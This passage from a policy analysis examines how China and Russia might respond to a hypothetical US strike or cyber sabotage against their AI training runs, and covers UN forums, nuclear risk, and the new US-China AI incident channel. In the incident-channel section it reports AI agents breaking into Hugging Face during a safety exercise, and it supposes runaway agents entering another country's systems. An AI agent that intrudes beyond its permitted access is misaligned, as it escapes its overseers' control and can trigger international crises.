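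A Chinese strike on the ship or base that launched the missiles would be the easiest to justify legally. Hu's other targets are harder to justify. American companies' data centers in Asia are in countries such as Japan and Singapore, which might have had no part in the attack on China. China allowed the Council to condemn Iran for attacking its Gulf neighbors in 2026, so it would have trouble defending similar attacks of its own. It would also have to explain why bombing a commercial data center is acceptable in Japan if it is close to terrorism in China.

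China could launch an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead without breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. American officers watching the missile approach would have no reliable way to know that the warhead was conventional.

#### Whether China would answer hackers with force

The cyber column is somewhat uncertain because of the PLA textbook's idea of a political first shot. If breaking into a Chinese network counted as one, Chinese commanders could claim a right to respond with missile strikes.

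That would stretch the textbook's wording, because it refers to violations of "sovereignty and territorial integrity" together, and altering code does not take territory. China answered the 2022 university case and the 2025 timekeeping case with accusations and demands, which also suggests it would show restraint. But China did not claim in either case to have lost anything as valuable as months of work on a leading model.

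#### What Russia would mean by "terrorism"

Russia's label for the sabotage is the least certain of the four. A ruined training run would leave no wreckage, unlike the attack on Nord Stream, which was physical and visible. The Foreign Ministry might therefore prefer to call the sabotage a cyberattack and use it to argue for the treaty Russia has proposed.

If Moscow called the attack terrorism, it could later try to use the Foreign Ministry's test for preemptive strikes on terrorists to justify striking the saboteurs' bases abroad. Its handling of Nord Stream gives no sign that it would, and the saboteur in this case has nuclear weapons.

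Russia would probably respond to a missile strike with a nuclear warning, but what it would do next is harder to predict. The Kremlin gave such a warning when Ukraine fired American ballistic missiles into Russia. But a dozen cruise missiles aimed at a center with no role in the nuclear forces would not clearly meet any of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine.

#### Which forum would matter

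Both governments would start at the Security Council, where the United States would veto any resolution against itself. The General Assembly would then debate the matter, as it has after every veto since 2022.

China would probably welcome that debate. It has courted developing countries on AI, and Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen asked for a UN role in governing military AI in June 2026. Russia would get less sympathy from the states that condemned its invasion of Ukraine, although many of them would still object to an American strike on Russian territory.

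Neither country could easily sue at the International Court of Justice, which can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. China, Russia and the United States have all declined to accept it for cases in general.

### Where the two would part

The size of China's AI program makes the American argument against it more plausible. Chinese companies build some of the world's best models, so Washington could at least claim that one of them was nearing superintelligence. Beijing might reply that it never sought superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not pursuing AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). But Chinese companies have their own aims, and American officials would certainly quote Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie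 Wu, who said in 2025 that his company was working toward superintelligence.

Russia has a better factual defense than China, because it could say that its AI program is far too small to threaten anyone. But it would be very reluctant to say so, since that would contradict what Vladimir Putin tells Russians about technological sovereignty. Moscow would more likely demand proof, as it did over Iran.

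A single strike would also affect the two countries differently. China has many large data centers and could move work from a damaged one to others, though chip controls would make the lost equipment hard to replace. A strike on Russia's largest center might destroy a substantial part of the country's capacity to train models, while doing little to change who leads in AI. Washington would therefore find it harder to show that the strike on Russia was necessary.

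Their legal positions differ too. China has told the UN that self-defense requires an armed attack, and it could repeat that position almost word for word after a missile strike. The idea of a political "first shot" would embarrass Beijing, but it could dismiss that as textbook theory. Russia can't disown Putin's claim about Ukraine in the same way, because the claim is in an official notice to the Security Council. If Moscow told the Council that a future danger can't justify force, the American ambassador could quote Putin's speech in reply.

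A planner in Washington should see the largest difference in the risk of nuclear use. After a strike on China, the main worry is a conventional war that strains its no-first-use pledge. Russia openly threatens a nuclear response to some conventional attacks, but it has not used nuclear weapons despite many attacks on its territory since 2022. China has not faced comparable attacks.

Beijing and Moscow would probably support each other in the UN Security Council. China voted for Russia's draft resolutions on Syria in 2018 and Nord Stream in 2023. But China abstained over Ukraine, which suggests that if an American strike on Russia led to a wider war, it would try to avoid endorsing everything Russia did next.

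### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

By the time of the CNAS controversy, Washington and Beijing were already preparing to talk about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), at earlier talks in Switzerland in 2024, a Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, says Chinese officials suspect a trap whenever Washington proposes limits on a capability. The two countries still agreed later in 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

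American interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. In September, Chinese and American officials, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, discussed AI during trade consultations. Xinhua described the exchanges as candid and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

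Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese government's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" in both places. The difference is mostly vocabulary, since President Donald Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House's wording doesn't mean that Beijing has agreed to discuss limits on systems smarter than people.

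The two governments have published little about how the channel would work. The White House document doesn't name the agencies that would run it or the kinds of incident that would require a call, as the Arabic news site Arab48 points out. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In November he said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

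United Daily News reported that the next round would take place on November 27, but it is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. In October, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had declined to give a date and referred the question to "the competent authorities", according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account, China says that AI should stay under human control but gives no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti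 nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An Algorithm Must Not Decide Over Life and Death"). The agreement concerns how armies use AI, and would not stop a human commander from ordering an attack on a data center.

#### What the channel could do in this case

The channel would be little use once missiles had been launched. The two militaries have other ways to talk, and their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

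The channel could matter more in the cyber version, because China might not know whether it was looking at sabotage or an accident. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that one trigger for a call would be an AI agent getting into another country's systems without permission. This has already happened between companies. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese laboratory's systems and ruined a training run, Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government, and a quick, believable explanation could prevent a crisis.

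A saboteur could exploit the same history. Washington could ruin the run deliberately and then use the channel to blame a runaway agent. China would have to decide whether to believe that explanation, probably without access to the company's records. But lying over the channel would also hurt Washington, since neither side would trust it in the next emergency.

The dialogue also weakens Washington's legal case in both versions, because it gives the United States a peaceful way to raise its fears about a Chinese training run. China could object that the attack came during negotiations, as it did over Iran. Russia is not part of the dialogue, so it could not make that argument unless it had a similar dialogue of its own.

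### When either might stay silent

Neither government could ignore a missile strike that the United States had announced, but either could conceal what it had lost. Russia has even tried to hide an attack itself. When its Black Sea flagship, the *Moskva*, sank in April 2022, Ukraine said it had hit the ship with missiles, while Russia's Defense Ministry blamed a fire and exploding ammunition.

Both governments are much more likely to stay silent after a covert operation. If China announced that sabotage had ruined a training run, it would confirm to the saboteur that the operation had worked and reveal that the laboratory's security was poor. The laboratory's customers might wonder what else the saboteur had altered. Russia would also face the embarrassment of revealing how few computers it had. Iran faced a similar choice after Stuxnet and played down the damage.

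A government may also keep quiet because it doesn't want to fight. If Beijing publicly blamed the United States, many Chinese people would expect a strong response. After the Galwan valley clash with India in 2020, China waited eight months before announcing that four of its soldiers had died. The delay gave its diplomats time to negotiate before the public knew about the deaths.

China's two accusations against the National Security Agency are evidence that it might disclose an attack voluntarily, since nobody forced it to publish them. But in those cases China could present itself as a defender who had caught a thief. It also chose when to go public. The Ministry of State Security disclosed the operation against the timekeeping center about three years after it says the hacking began. After the sabotage of an AI model, China might likewise fix the damage in private and publish the accusation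 when it was useful in some other dispute.

Silence weakens the legal position of a government that wants other states to treat sovereignty as a binding rule online. Lawyers trying to establish what customary law forbids look at how victims respond. They shouldn't count silence as acceptance if the victim didn't know what had happened, but if Beijing knew and said nothing, Washington could later cite the lack of protest. China could partly avoid this problem by complaining privately through the incident channel, which would let it object without publicly admitting that anything had gone wrong.
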